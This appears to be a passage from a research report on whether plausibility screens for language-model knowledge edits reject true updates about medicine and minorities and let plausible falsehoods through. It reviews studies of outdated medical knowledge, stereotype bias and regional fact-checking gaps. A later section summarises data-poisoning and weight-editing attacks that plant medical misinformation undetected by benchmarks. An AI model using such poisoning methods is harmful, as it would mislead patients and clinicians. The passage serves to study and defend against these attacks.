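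| Model | F1 against older verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts | Answers giving the older verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1 |

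Six of the eight models matched the older verdicts better than the latest ones, though for Mistral the difference was tiny. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight have memorised outdated knowledge.

The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the older one 33% of the time, and always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time. A model could therefore score 40% by being cautious, without having memorised anything. The models' explanations are more convincing evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that models often relied on old reviews, some a decade out of date.

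They also found a likely cause in OLMo 2's public training data. The titles of older Cochrane reviews tended to appear there more often, because those reviews have had more time to spread across the web. A screen that takes its priors from such a model would tend to favour the conclusion that people have repeated most often.

The models received no new medical evidence, so these errors don't show that they reject it. In the terms used for deployed chatbots, the errors are ignorance or reliance on old memories, not disbelief.

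### Current advice that a model rejects

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing a screen. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) took current recommendations from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines are widely used by cancer doctors, and asked Qwen3-4B whether each one was correct. When the model rejected a recommendation, they asked what it would recommend instead and wrote training questions based on the difference between its answer and the guideline.

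This first step is effectively a yes-or-no screen, and every recommendation it selected was a false rejection. There were enough of them to write 2,530 different patient cases. Huang and colleagues were looking for rejected recommendations, so their collection doesn't give a false rejection rate, but it shows that a small model given no evidence will reject many sound medical recommendations.

The model could still learn from such material. The best training format gave it several related patients at once and a shared list of possible answers. After this training, Qwen3-4B correctly classified the stage of 64.8% of cancer cases in a separate test, up from 57.6%. Its score on a broader test of professional medical tasks rose from 0.247 to 0.263. Direct weight editing with AlphaEdit barely improved the cancer result (57.9%) and cut the broader score to 0.087. A developer has reason to reject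 a weight edit that does this much damage elsewhere, whether or not its content is plausible.

A developer who tunes a screen against an outdated answer key could count the rejection of a correct update as a success. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on an older set of lung cancer questions, and the guidelines had made most of that set's official answers outdated. The best-trained model's score on it fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. The model may have lost some of those points by giving newer, correct answers that were marked wrong, but AlphaEdit's score fell even further, though it showed little sign of having learned the new material.

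### Recognising a revision without using all of it

Doctors normally receive medical updates together with the reasons for them. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models under similar conditions. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes in recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. In the main test, each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then wrote an up-to-date recommendation.

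GPT-5 then graded each answer separately on whether it reflected the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models as percentages.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
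| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Even when Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised that the advice had changed, about one in five of its answers left something out or got something wrong. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it hardly narrowed with size.

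The details for Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, suggest that resistance to new evidence accounts for only a small part of this gap. The model failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% of all its answers kept outdated content, so at most about a seventh of the incomplete answers did. The common errors included leaving out a minor detail or an important condition, applying the advice to the wrong patients, and giving it the wrong strength. For example, if a new guideline recommended a drug only for adults with healthy kidneys, an answer might recommend it for all adults. That is a serious mistake, but the answer does include the new drug.

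Replacements, where new advice takes the place of old, should meet the most resistance. There were only 73 of them, and Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 30 (41.1%), the lowest rate for any type of change. It recognised 69 (94.5%), so at least 39 of the 43 incomplete answers reflected the replacement but missed part of it.

Outdated content turned up most often when the new advice was close to the old. It appeared in 10.7% of answers about a change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation and 10.6% where guidance had been extended to more patients, compared with 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. After adjusting for text length and other differences, Zeng and colleagues found clearly higher retention of outdated content for four types of change, which did not include replacement. If the model were rejecting new advice as implausible, it should resist the most drastic changes most. The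 model was also less likely to incorporate longer new recommendations fully, which fits incomplete use better than refusal.

Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over older guidance. This reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. If the main problem had been that the model kept using the old advice, the instruction should have helped more. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it can't establish the cause. Even the 5.9% may not come from the model's memory, because the old recommendation was in the prompt and the model could have copied it.

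Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample that overrepresented selected types of case. They judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect. The other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline. Incomplete use is therefore a danger to patients, but it needs a different remedy from refusal. Lowering a screen's threshold would not help, but testing each condition of a new guideline after the edit might.

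Both medical studies used Qwen3-4B, which rejected many current cancer recommendations when given them alone but recognised nine in ten guideline changes when given the evidence. The recommendations and tasks differed, so the contrast is only a rough measure of the effect of evidence. It suggests that developers should give the screen the new guideline before it scores an edit based on it, so that it accepts more true revisions. However, models also accept false medical claims when someone presents them convincingly.

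## Comparisons between groups: facts about minorities

A model can rate a true fact about a minority as implausible because little text mentions it, or because much of the text repeats a stereotype that contradicts it. Many facts about small communities never get wide coverage, so a later model may rate them as unlikely as an earlier one did. A new cancer guideline, by contrast, soon appears in journals, hospital protocols and news reports, so the next model will probably be trained on text about it.

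### Rare facts and stereotyped ones

A plausibility screen can reject true facts about people who rarely appear in a model's training data. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of 232 possible birthplaces to build test edits. If a model has read nothing about a midwife from a small town and spreads its probability evenly over that list, each place gets about 0.4%. A screen with a 1% threshold would then reject her true birthplace along with the 231 false ones. The same model would give a famous footballer's true birthplace nearly all the probability, so it would pass.

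Unfamiliar names make this worse if the screen scores whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a name that is 10,000 times rarer than "Smith" lowers the log-probability by 9.2, although the name's rarity doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Scoring only the answer options reduces this problem.

The standard test for stereotypes is *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021). One of its stories describes a tour of the dormitory rooms of two students, one obese and one not, without saying whose room was sloppy. When asked whose room was sloppy, UnifiedQA, a leading question-answering model at the time, chose the obese student 80.1% of the time and never chose the other. When asked whose room was neat, it chose the non-obese student 88.9% of the time and never the obese one. With no information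 about the rooms, the two students should be equally likely. These figures come from only 72 examples and count answers rather than measure probabilities, but a model like this would probably assign a low prior to the claim that the non-obese student's room was sloppy.

A mild stereotype usually won't push a claim below a low threshold. If a stereotype lowers a claim's probability from 50% to 30%, the claim still easily passes a 1% threshold. Stereotypes matter more when the probability is divided among many possible answers. Halevy and colleagues' list has 90 countries of citizenship, so an even split gives each about 1.1%, just enough to pass. A stereotype that halves one country's share pushes it below the threshold.

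Facts about a group also differ from facts about one member. As Parrish and colleagues note, older adults are more likely on average to have trouble hearing, but this doesn't establish which of two people in a story has trouble. The average also isn't evidence against a report that a particular 78-year-old hears perfectly. An edit about her should change the model's answers about her but not its answers about older adults in general. A screen that scores the edit without evidence can rely on little except the average, so an error about the group can cause it to reject true edits about many members.

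### When the text states the answer

BBQ contains 58,492 questions about nine kinds of bias, including age, race, religion and disability. Half the questions come with a text that states the answer. In one, a 78-year-old eagerly greets everyone at a book club, while a 22-year-old holds back because they can't remember some members' names. The question is who was forgetful. The stated answer contradicts a stereotype as often as it matches one.

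Models from 2021 were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average when the answer stated in the text matched a stereotype than when it conflicted with the stereotype. For gender, the gap was over five points in most of the models. Stereotypes influenced the models much more when the text left the answer open. The correct response was then "unknown", and up to 77% of the models' errors followed the stereotype. A screen that scores an edit on its own is closer to this second situation, because it has no text stating the answer.

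More recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The bias score is positive if a model's answers lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. The last column is this report's own calculation, based on the assumptions that Anthropic used the original formula for the score and that every error was a failure to name anyone.

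| Model | Correct when the text states the answer (%) | Correct when it doesn't (%) | Bias score when the text states the answer (%) | Implied gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9 | 100 | −0.91 | 1.6 points in favour of answers that contradict a stereotype |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 100 | −2.00 | 3.3 points in favour of answers that contradict one |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1 | 99.9 | −1.84 | 3.1 points in favour of answers that contradict one |
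| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4 | 98.6 | +1.77 | 2.6 points in favour of answers that confirm one |

Three of the four models have overcorrected. According to Anthropic, a negative score means the model is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the right person would confirm a stereotype. For Opus 5, the implied gap is about as large as the 2021 average, but in the opposite direction. A screen built on such a model might reject slightly more true edits that fit a stereotype than true edits that contradict one.

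The larger problem is that these models miss between 10% and 28% of answers that the text states. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) warns that a model that always answered "unknown" would appear unbiased when it might not be, which is why BBQ includes questions with stated answers. Removing bias doesn't have to cause this problem. Llama models debiased with the method in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still tend to answer correctly when the text is clear.

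A near-zero bias score on BBQ doesn't guarantee that a screen would treat groups alike, because BBQ counts the answers a model chooses, whereas a screen uses probabilities. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that UnQover, an earlier benchmark that compares the probabilities of two unsupported answers, probably detects some biases that BBQ misses. If a model puts 99% of its probability on "cannot be determined", 0.8% on one person and 0.2% on another, its answer looks neutral. But a screen with a 0.5% threshold would accept an edit naming the first person and reject one naming the second.

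### Fact-checking by region

The people in BBQ are invented, so a model can't have read about them, whereas audits of fact-checking use real claims. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) collected 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true, and asked five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate each as true, false or unclear. On statements from before the models' training cutoff, accuracy averaged 79.3% for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific (the paper's "Global North") and 65.3% for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East (its "Global South").

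Very few of these errors were true statements labeled false. Each model classified at most three of the 150 true statements as false and between 9 and 42 as unclear. Mirza and colleagues took the true statements from leading newspapers and suspect that many were already in the training data. These were therefore mostly familiar truths, which a screen would be least likely to reject.

The same group tested newer models on an updated set of statements in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model the statement alone, then with access to Wikipedia, and finally with the article that reported or debunked it.

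| Model | Help given | True claims called false (of 300) | True claims called unclear (of 300) | Accuracy, Global North (%) | Accuracy, Global South (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5 | 75 | 74.7 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 6 | 30 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 11 | 3 | 89.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 3 | 213 | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia | 7 | 182 | 63.0 | 34.0 |
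| Llama 3.3 70B | Wikipedia | 26 | 18 | 88.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | Article | 1 | 2 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Article | 1 | 4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Article | 1 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

The published counts of true claims called false aren't split by region. If all of those claims were among the 150 true statements from the Global South, the models without help would have called 3.3%, 4.0% and 7.3% of that group false, so these figures are upper limits. Ratings of "unclear" matter more. A screen that accepted only claims rated "true" would reject 27% of all the true statements with GPT-4o, 12% with Claude and 5% with Llama.

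Llama's regional gap came mostly from accepting falsehoods. Without help, it made 74 errors on Southern statements and 33 on Northern ones. It failed to accept only 14 true statements in total, so at least 27 of the 41 extra errors on Southern statements must be false claims that it didn't reject. Apart from any truths it refused, a screen built on this model would protect the Global South less well against falsehoods.

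With access to Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Claude gave definite verdicts much less often, and Llama labeled more than twice as many true claims false. Coelho and colleagues conclude that a general reference work has limited use for region-specific claims. Developers whose screens search a source before deciding should therefore not count a failed search against a claim if the source has little coverage of that region or community.

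When the models were given the right article, the regional gap shrank to two points or less. This made the task easy, because the article for a false claim was the fact-check itself. Still, the models readily accepted true Southern claims when given the report. Most of the disadvantage came from the models' prior knowledge, which is all that a plausibility screen uses.

### What an accepted edit does to other people's facts

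Refusing edits about minorities does harm, but accepting them can too. Halevy and colleagues made 3,516 edits to biographical facts in five models released between 2021 and 2023, then measured the models' confidence in facts about other people. For instance, after an edit changed someone's native language to English, the model's confidence that Barack Obama's native language is English should have stayed the same.

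Editing one person's citizenship with MEND, a method in which a second network computes the weight changes, lowered GPT-J's confidence in other people's citizenship. Confidence fell more for Black citizens of African countries and East Asian citizens of Asian countries than for citizens of North American countries. Simple finetuning did the most damage to facts about North Americans and Europeans, so which group is most affected depends partly on the editing method.

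Editing one fact about a person also changed the model's output on other facts about them. Before any edit, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of the people in one test. After an edit to the person's gender, this fell to 7% with MEMIT, which alters selected weights directly, and to 2% with MEND. After one edit, a description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow began by calling him "a female cat". Three annotators compared 252 pairs of longer texts from before and after MEMIT edits and found more sexism after edits to gender and more xenophobia after edits to citizenship.

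Most of these edits were false, turning men into women and Europeans into citizens of Asian, Middle Eastern or African countries. A screen might have stopped many of them and prevented the damage. But Halevy and colleagues point out that a model would need an accurate edit from male to female for some transgender women, and it could then describe them in the same dehumanising way. Rejecting the edit would leave the model wrong about their gender, while making it with this method could worsen the descriptions. The developer would need a better editing method more than a different screening threshold.

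These side effects could also distort a screen that uses the edited model to judge the next edit. If one edit lowers the model's confidence in true facts about Asian or African people, the screen will score later edits stating such facts as less plausible. Scoring every edit against a fixed copy of the original model would avoid this, but that copy would lack what the model has since learned.

### Edits meant to remove a bias

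A screen would probably reject some edits that correct a bias, because the bias lowers their probability. How many it rejects depends on the form of the edit. A screen can score a correction stated as a claim, such as "the thinner student's room was the sloppy one", but it cannot score the aim of making a model equally likely to describe a nurse as a man or a woman, because that aim is not a claim and has no probability to compare with the threshold.

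A developer would more likely pursue that aim by training the model on balanced examples, but a screen could unbalance them. Suppose a developer submits 500 sentences that fit a stereotype and 500 that contradict it. If the screen rejects 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, 475 and 300 remain. The accepted set is then 61% stereotypical, so training on it could strengthen the bias the developer wanted to remove. These rates are invented, but any screen that rejects more of the second group than of the first would tilt the set in the same direction. Pairing each stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts it, and accepting or rejecting the two together, would keep the set balanced.

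BBQ, the regional audits and Halevy and colleagues' experiments did not apply a plausibility screen to edits about minorities, so they don't measure how often one would actually refuse such edits. BBQ tests whether models use an answer stated in a story, and its stories were written for American English. The audits cover claims that reached major newspapers, and a region is a crude stand-in for a minority within it. Halevy and colleagues studied what happens after a model accepts an edit. A direct test could take true statements about members of different groups, match them for how often the people's names appear in the training text, and compare the shares that fall below the screen's threshold. Matching would help separate the effect of stereotypes from that of rarity.

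### Whose word counts

The wrong at stake may be what the philosopher Miranda Fricker called "testimonial injustice" in 2007, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, illustrate it with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigators found high levels of lead.

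Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI can amplify this injustice. A model learns from text that discredits some groups and repeats it to a huge audience while sounding objective. People then give the model too much credibility and the group too little. Kay and colleagues also describe hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make others understand an experience because they lack shared concepts for it. A screen might similarly reject a claim phrased in a community's own terms if those terms rarely occur in the training text.

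Kay and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 gave a lower death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. A screen could therefore accept a casualty figure in one language and reject it in another.

A screen that scores only the claim can't penalize senders for their identity, so it fits Fricker's definition poorly. It can still reject group members' claims about their own group more often than outsiders' claims about it. The fit is closer if the screen infers senders' reliability from how plausible their claims seem, because people who report surprising truths about their own community would then lose credibility on everything else.

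Models judge speakers by more than their record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models the records of two villagers who forecast a river's level. One was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Five of the models trusted the better forecaster more on natural explanations of other local events, such as that goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly more on explanations involving spirits. They also trusted the better forecaster's natural explanations less if the forecasts supposedly came from a river spirit rather than a marked post in the water, although the record was the same.

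This could disadvantage communities that describe sound observations in spiritual terms. But it isn't clearly a mistake, because a method of measurement gives more reason than a spirit's advice to expect success elsewhere. Guan's village is also fictional, and none of its disputed explanations has a known right answer.

### When a low prior is fair

A defender of screens can reply that using a calibrated prior is neither prejudiced nor insulting. If 0.5% of a country's people speak a minority language at home, then 0.5% is the right probability that a resident does, when nothing else is known about that person.

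The reply is correct about the prior but doesn't justify the refusal. Suppose the country has a million people and two languages, one of which only 5,000 people speak at home. A registry submits everyone's home language with one error per thousand records. It correctly lists 4,995 of the minority speakers and wrongly adds 995 majority speakers, so a record of the minority language is 83% likely to be true. A screen with a 1% threshold refuses every such record, because the prior is 0.5%, and refuses no records of the majority language. It blocks 4,995 true records along with 995 false ones.

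If the registry instead got one record in twenty wrong, only about 9% of its minority-language records would be true, and refusing them without further checks would be reasonable. The reply therefore holds when the source is unreliable and the screen has no better evidence.

It also assumes that the prior is calibrated for the group in question. A model that is right about 92% of 900 claims concerning the majority and 72% of 100 claims concerning a minority is right about 90% of claims overall. If it assigns 90% confidence to every claim, it is calibrated on average but overconfident about the minority. The regional audits give some reason to expect such differences, although they measured accuracy, not confidence.

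Even with accurate priors, an overall error rate can hide what happens to a small group. In the first registry example, the screen rejects only 0.5% of all true records, which a developer might consider excellent. But all the rejected records belong to speakers of the minority language, and the model ends up with no correct record of anyone who speaks it.

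## Attack and detection studies: do plausible falsehoods pass

A developer might accept losses like these if the screen kept out the most damaging falsehoods. The false acceptance rate doesn't measure this, because a wrong golf story and a wrong drug dose each count as one falsehood. The share of potential harm that the screen prevents is a more useful figure.

### Acceptance times harm

The danger of a false edit is the product of two numbers:

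> danger = probability that the screen accepts the edit × harm the edit does if accepted

In the invented batch of 1,000 edits, the screen accepted 4% of absurd falsehoods and 90% of plausible ones. An absurd falsehood would have to do 22.5 times as much harm as a plausible one for the two to carry the same expected harm per submitted edit. The screen stopped 53 of the 100 falsehoods, and so prevented 53% of the harm if all were equally harmful. That share falls to 18% if each plausible falsehood does ten times as much harm as an absurd one, and rises to 88% if the reverse is true.

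A plausibility screen is bound to accept plausible falsehoods more often than absurd ones. Whether the plausible ones also do more harm once accepted is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect either answer. Absurd claims can be more harmful because they can be further from the truth. In the ClashEval test, GPT-4o rejected 300 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine but accepted 45 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. A patient who took 300 mg would be in more danger, but a pharmacist would be more likely to question that prescription than one for 45 mg. People who use a model's answers also judge plausibility, so a falsehood that passes the screen because it sounds reasonable may get past them too.

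### Misinformation in medical training data

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical falsehoods. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the team's hospital system. The standard open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned models, probably because the benchmarks sample medical knowledge broadly, so a model can be wrong about a few targeted topics without losing many points.

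Direct edits can be equally hard to notice. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing just 1.1% of a model's weights inserted incorrect biomedical facts. These then appeared in the model's output, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The test covered 1,025 facts. A screen would not have examined these edits, because an attacker who can already alter the weights doesn't have to submit changes to it.

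Developers who test only the finished model may therefore miss both kinds of tampering. The probes that Slocum and colleagues trained also missed many plausible implanted facts. These failures are the best argument for checking the content itself, either before it enters the model or when the model outputs it.

Alber and colleagues compared models' outputs with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of stated relationships between items such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models produced. It runs in near real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

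The check compares content with the graph instead of relying on the model's sense of what is plausible. This matters most after a successful attack, when the poisoned model may rate the planted falsehood as likely but the graph is unchanged. The check can also catch falsehoods that sound reasonable. One of the team's examples of misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which an unpoisoned model would probably rate as implausible anyway. But the same model might accept a false claim that one common drug is safe to take with another, and that claim could still conflict with the graph.

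The 91.9% was measured only on malicious content, so it doesn't show how many sound statements the check would flag. If one statement in 100 were malicious and the check also flagged 5% of the sound ones (an invented figure), only about one flag in six would be correct. The graph would also lack true relationships discovered after it was compiled. Its maintainers can add these once they have seen the evidence, whereas a plausibility screen would keep rejecting them.

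Alber and colleagues needed to poison only a tiny share of the training data, which also limits what partial screening can achieve. If a screen stopped nine in ten poisoned documents, an attacker would have to supply ten times as many, but that would still be only one part in 10,000 of the training data.

### False advice in clinical notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on fabricated medical claims with more than 3.4 million prompts, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Science-Based Medicine, the basic prompt asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it was medically incorrect, so the models were in effect working as yes-or-no screens. Other versions of the prompt added a bad argument for the claim, such as that many people supported it.

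The table combines figures from Science-Based Medicine and from Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*.

| Where or how the false claim appeared | Accepted as true |
|---|---|
| Real hospital discharge notes, basic prompt | 46.1% |
| Health myths from Reddit, basic prompt | 8.9% |
| All material, basic prompt | 32% |
| All material, with a senior clinician's endorsement | 35% |
| All material, with a warning about ignoring the advice | 34% |
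| All material, with the argument that many people support it | about 12% |

The material consisted of the notes, the myths and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and validated.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording affects these models more than its accuracy does, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% seems to support this, but the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Doctors made up the recommendations in the notes, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models had probably been trained on rebuttals of many of them. The gap could come from the writing or from the claims' plausibility or familiarity. Adding a senior clinician's endorsement to the same claims raised acceptance by only three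 points.

If clinical style misleads the models, a screen could avoid much of the problem by scoring the claim without the note around it. But if the invented recommendations sounded reasonable in themselves, they would pass that screen too. Putting the same claims into both formats would separate the two effects.

A typical plausibility screen might let through more than 46.1% of such claims. A model asked for a verdict will usually call a claim false if it gives the claim a probability below about 50%. A screen with a 1% threshold accepts a claim to which the model gives a probability of 20%, even though the model would call it false if asked. Raising the threshold to 50% would remove this difference, but the screen would then reject nearly every surprising truth.

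Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while the small Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything. A model that also rejected every correct recommendation would get the same score.

### Knowing that a claim is false and repeating it

An explicit screen has an advantage over a chatbot's own caution. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models don't reliably resist requests for medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to identify the request as flawed. Their tendency to be helpful overrides that knowledge. A screen uses only the model's probability for the claim, so this tendency doesn't affect the result.

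Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, found a similar gap on 500 contested historical events, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one. For the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, in which a Soviet waste tank exploded and spread radiation, the revisionist version was official silence or a small industrial accident. Under neutral prompts, judges rated between 11% and 32% of responses from five medium-sized models as departing from the factual account. This rose to between 81% and 97% when the prompt explicitly asked for the revisionist version, but those figures mostly measure obedience, since a model can write propaganda on request without rating it as true. The neutral-prompt figures are more relevant to a screen, though they include responses that invented a different event or left out the worst facts, as well as those that endorsed the false account.

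### Chatbots and false news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots' results from August 2024 and August 2025.

| Response to a prompt about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
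| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the headline figure, the doubling in the second row, to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search, stopped declining questions and began to draw on unreliable sites. Correct answers also rose. For every 31 refusals that disappeared, there were in effect 17 more falsehoods and 14 more debunks. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the change is worthwhile only if the harm of repeating a falsehood is less than 0.82 times the good of a debunk. Most people would probably put the harm higher, which favours the chatbots' earlier practice of declining some questions.

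The audit is weaker support for a tight screen than it appears. The earlier refusals cited knowledge cutoffs or sensitive subjects, not implausibility. Every claim in the audit was false, so refusing could not reject a surprising truth. The loss of refusals also can't explain Perplexity's decline. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to lose, yet a year later it repeated 46.67% of them. Claude repeated 10% and Gemini 16.67%, so chatbots that all answered every question differed widely in how many falsehoods they repeated. Better handling of sources might have helped Perplexity more than refusing.

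The August 2025 audit included a made-up story from a Russian influence operation. In the story, Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. Politicians sometimes insult voters, so little in the story would show that it was false. Checking who had reported it would have been more useful than judging whether it sounded plausible.

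Later audits found lower rates, although the claims and the chatbots changed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at more than 28%. In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge the falsehoods more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

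Asked how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition calling for the president's resignation, ChatGPT observed that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. A plausibility screen might have helped here, because so many signatures would be extraordinary, but ChatGPT's objection to the source would apply equally to a believable number.

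A falsehood can also be a small change to a true story. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about BBC stories, most of them less than a day old. Models that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the researchers subtly altered a fact in the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Changing one detail of a real event barely affects its plausibility, so a plausibility screen would have little basis for rejecting it. Noticing a false premise wasn't enough to answer correctly. The model that detected the most false premises, 80% of them, ranked second in accuracy, behind one that detected 59% but was better at finding the right source.

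A stricter screen would therefore catch few altered details unless it also rejected much of the real news. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots almost always answered correctly once they retrieved a correct source, and that retrieval failures caused over 70% of errors on the ordinary questions.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that chatbots both accepted falsehoods and rejected truths. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, shortly before publishing their articles. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. In most, the chatbot accepted a fake or wrongly captioned image, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window. In four, it denied something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro twice called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and Grok wrongly denied that the party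 Reform UK had made a promise about prescriptions and that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

Those four don't mean that false rejections are rare. Full Fact asked mostly about misinformation, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a truth. It also doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate a rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images.

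When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Mamdani, but its corrected answer denied that he was mayor. For breaking news, these results favour delaying a decision over raising or lowering the threshold. A developer could hold a doubtful edit for a few days, then score it again using any new reporting.

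### Harm from stories that nobody flagged

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured harm, which none of these tests did, in a 2024 paper in *Science* on vaccine stories on Facebook. They defined a story's impact as its persuasive effect multiplied by the number of people who saw it. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they estimated both. They showed headlines from 130 stories to thousands of survey participants and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. From the results, they predicted the effect of 13,206 links that were widely viewed in the first three months of the US vaccine rollout, then combined the predictions with Facebook's viewing figures.

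Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view, but they received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 46 times as much in total as the flagged stories did. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

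Unflagged links of every kind had about 330 times as many views as flagged ones, and vaccine-sceptical links accounted for only part of those views. Dividing 330 by 46 gives about seven, so a flagged story did at most about seven times as much harm per view as an unflagged sceptical one. If a similar ratio held between absurd and plausible edits, plausible falsehoods would be more dangerous, because absurd ones would need a ratio of 22.5 to be equally dangerous under the invented refusal rates.

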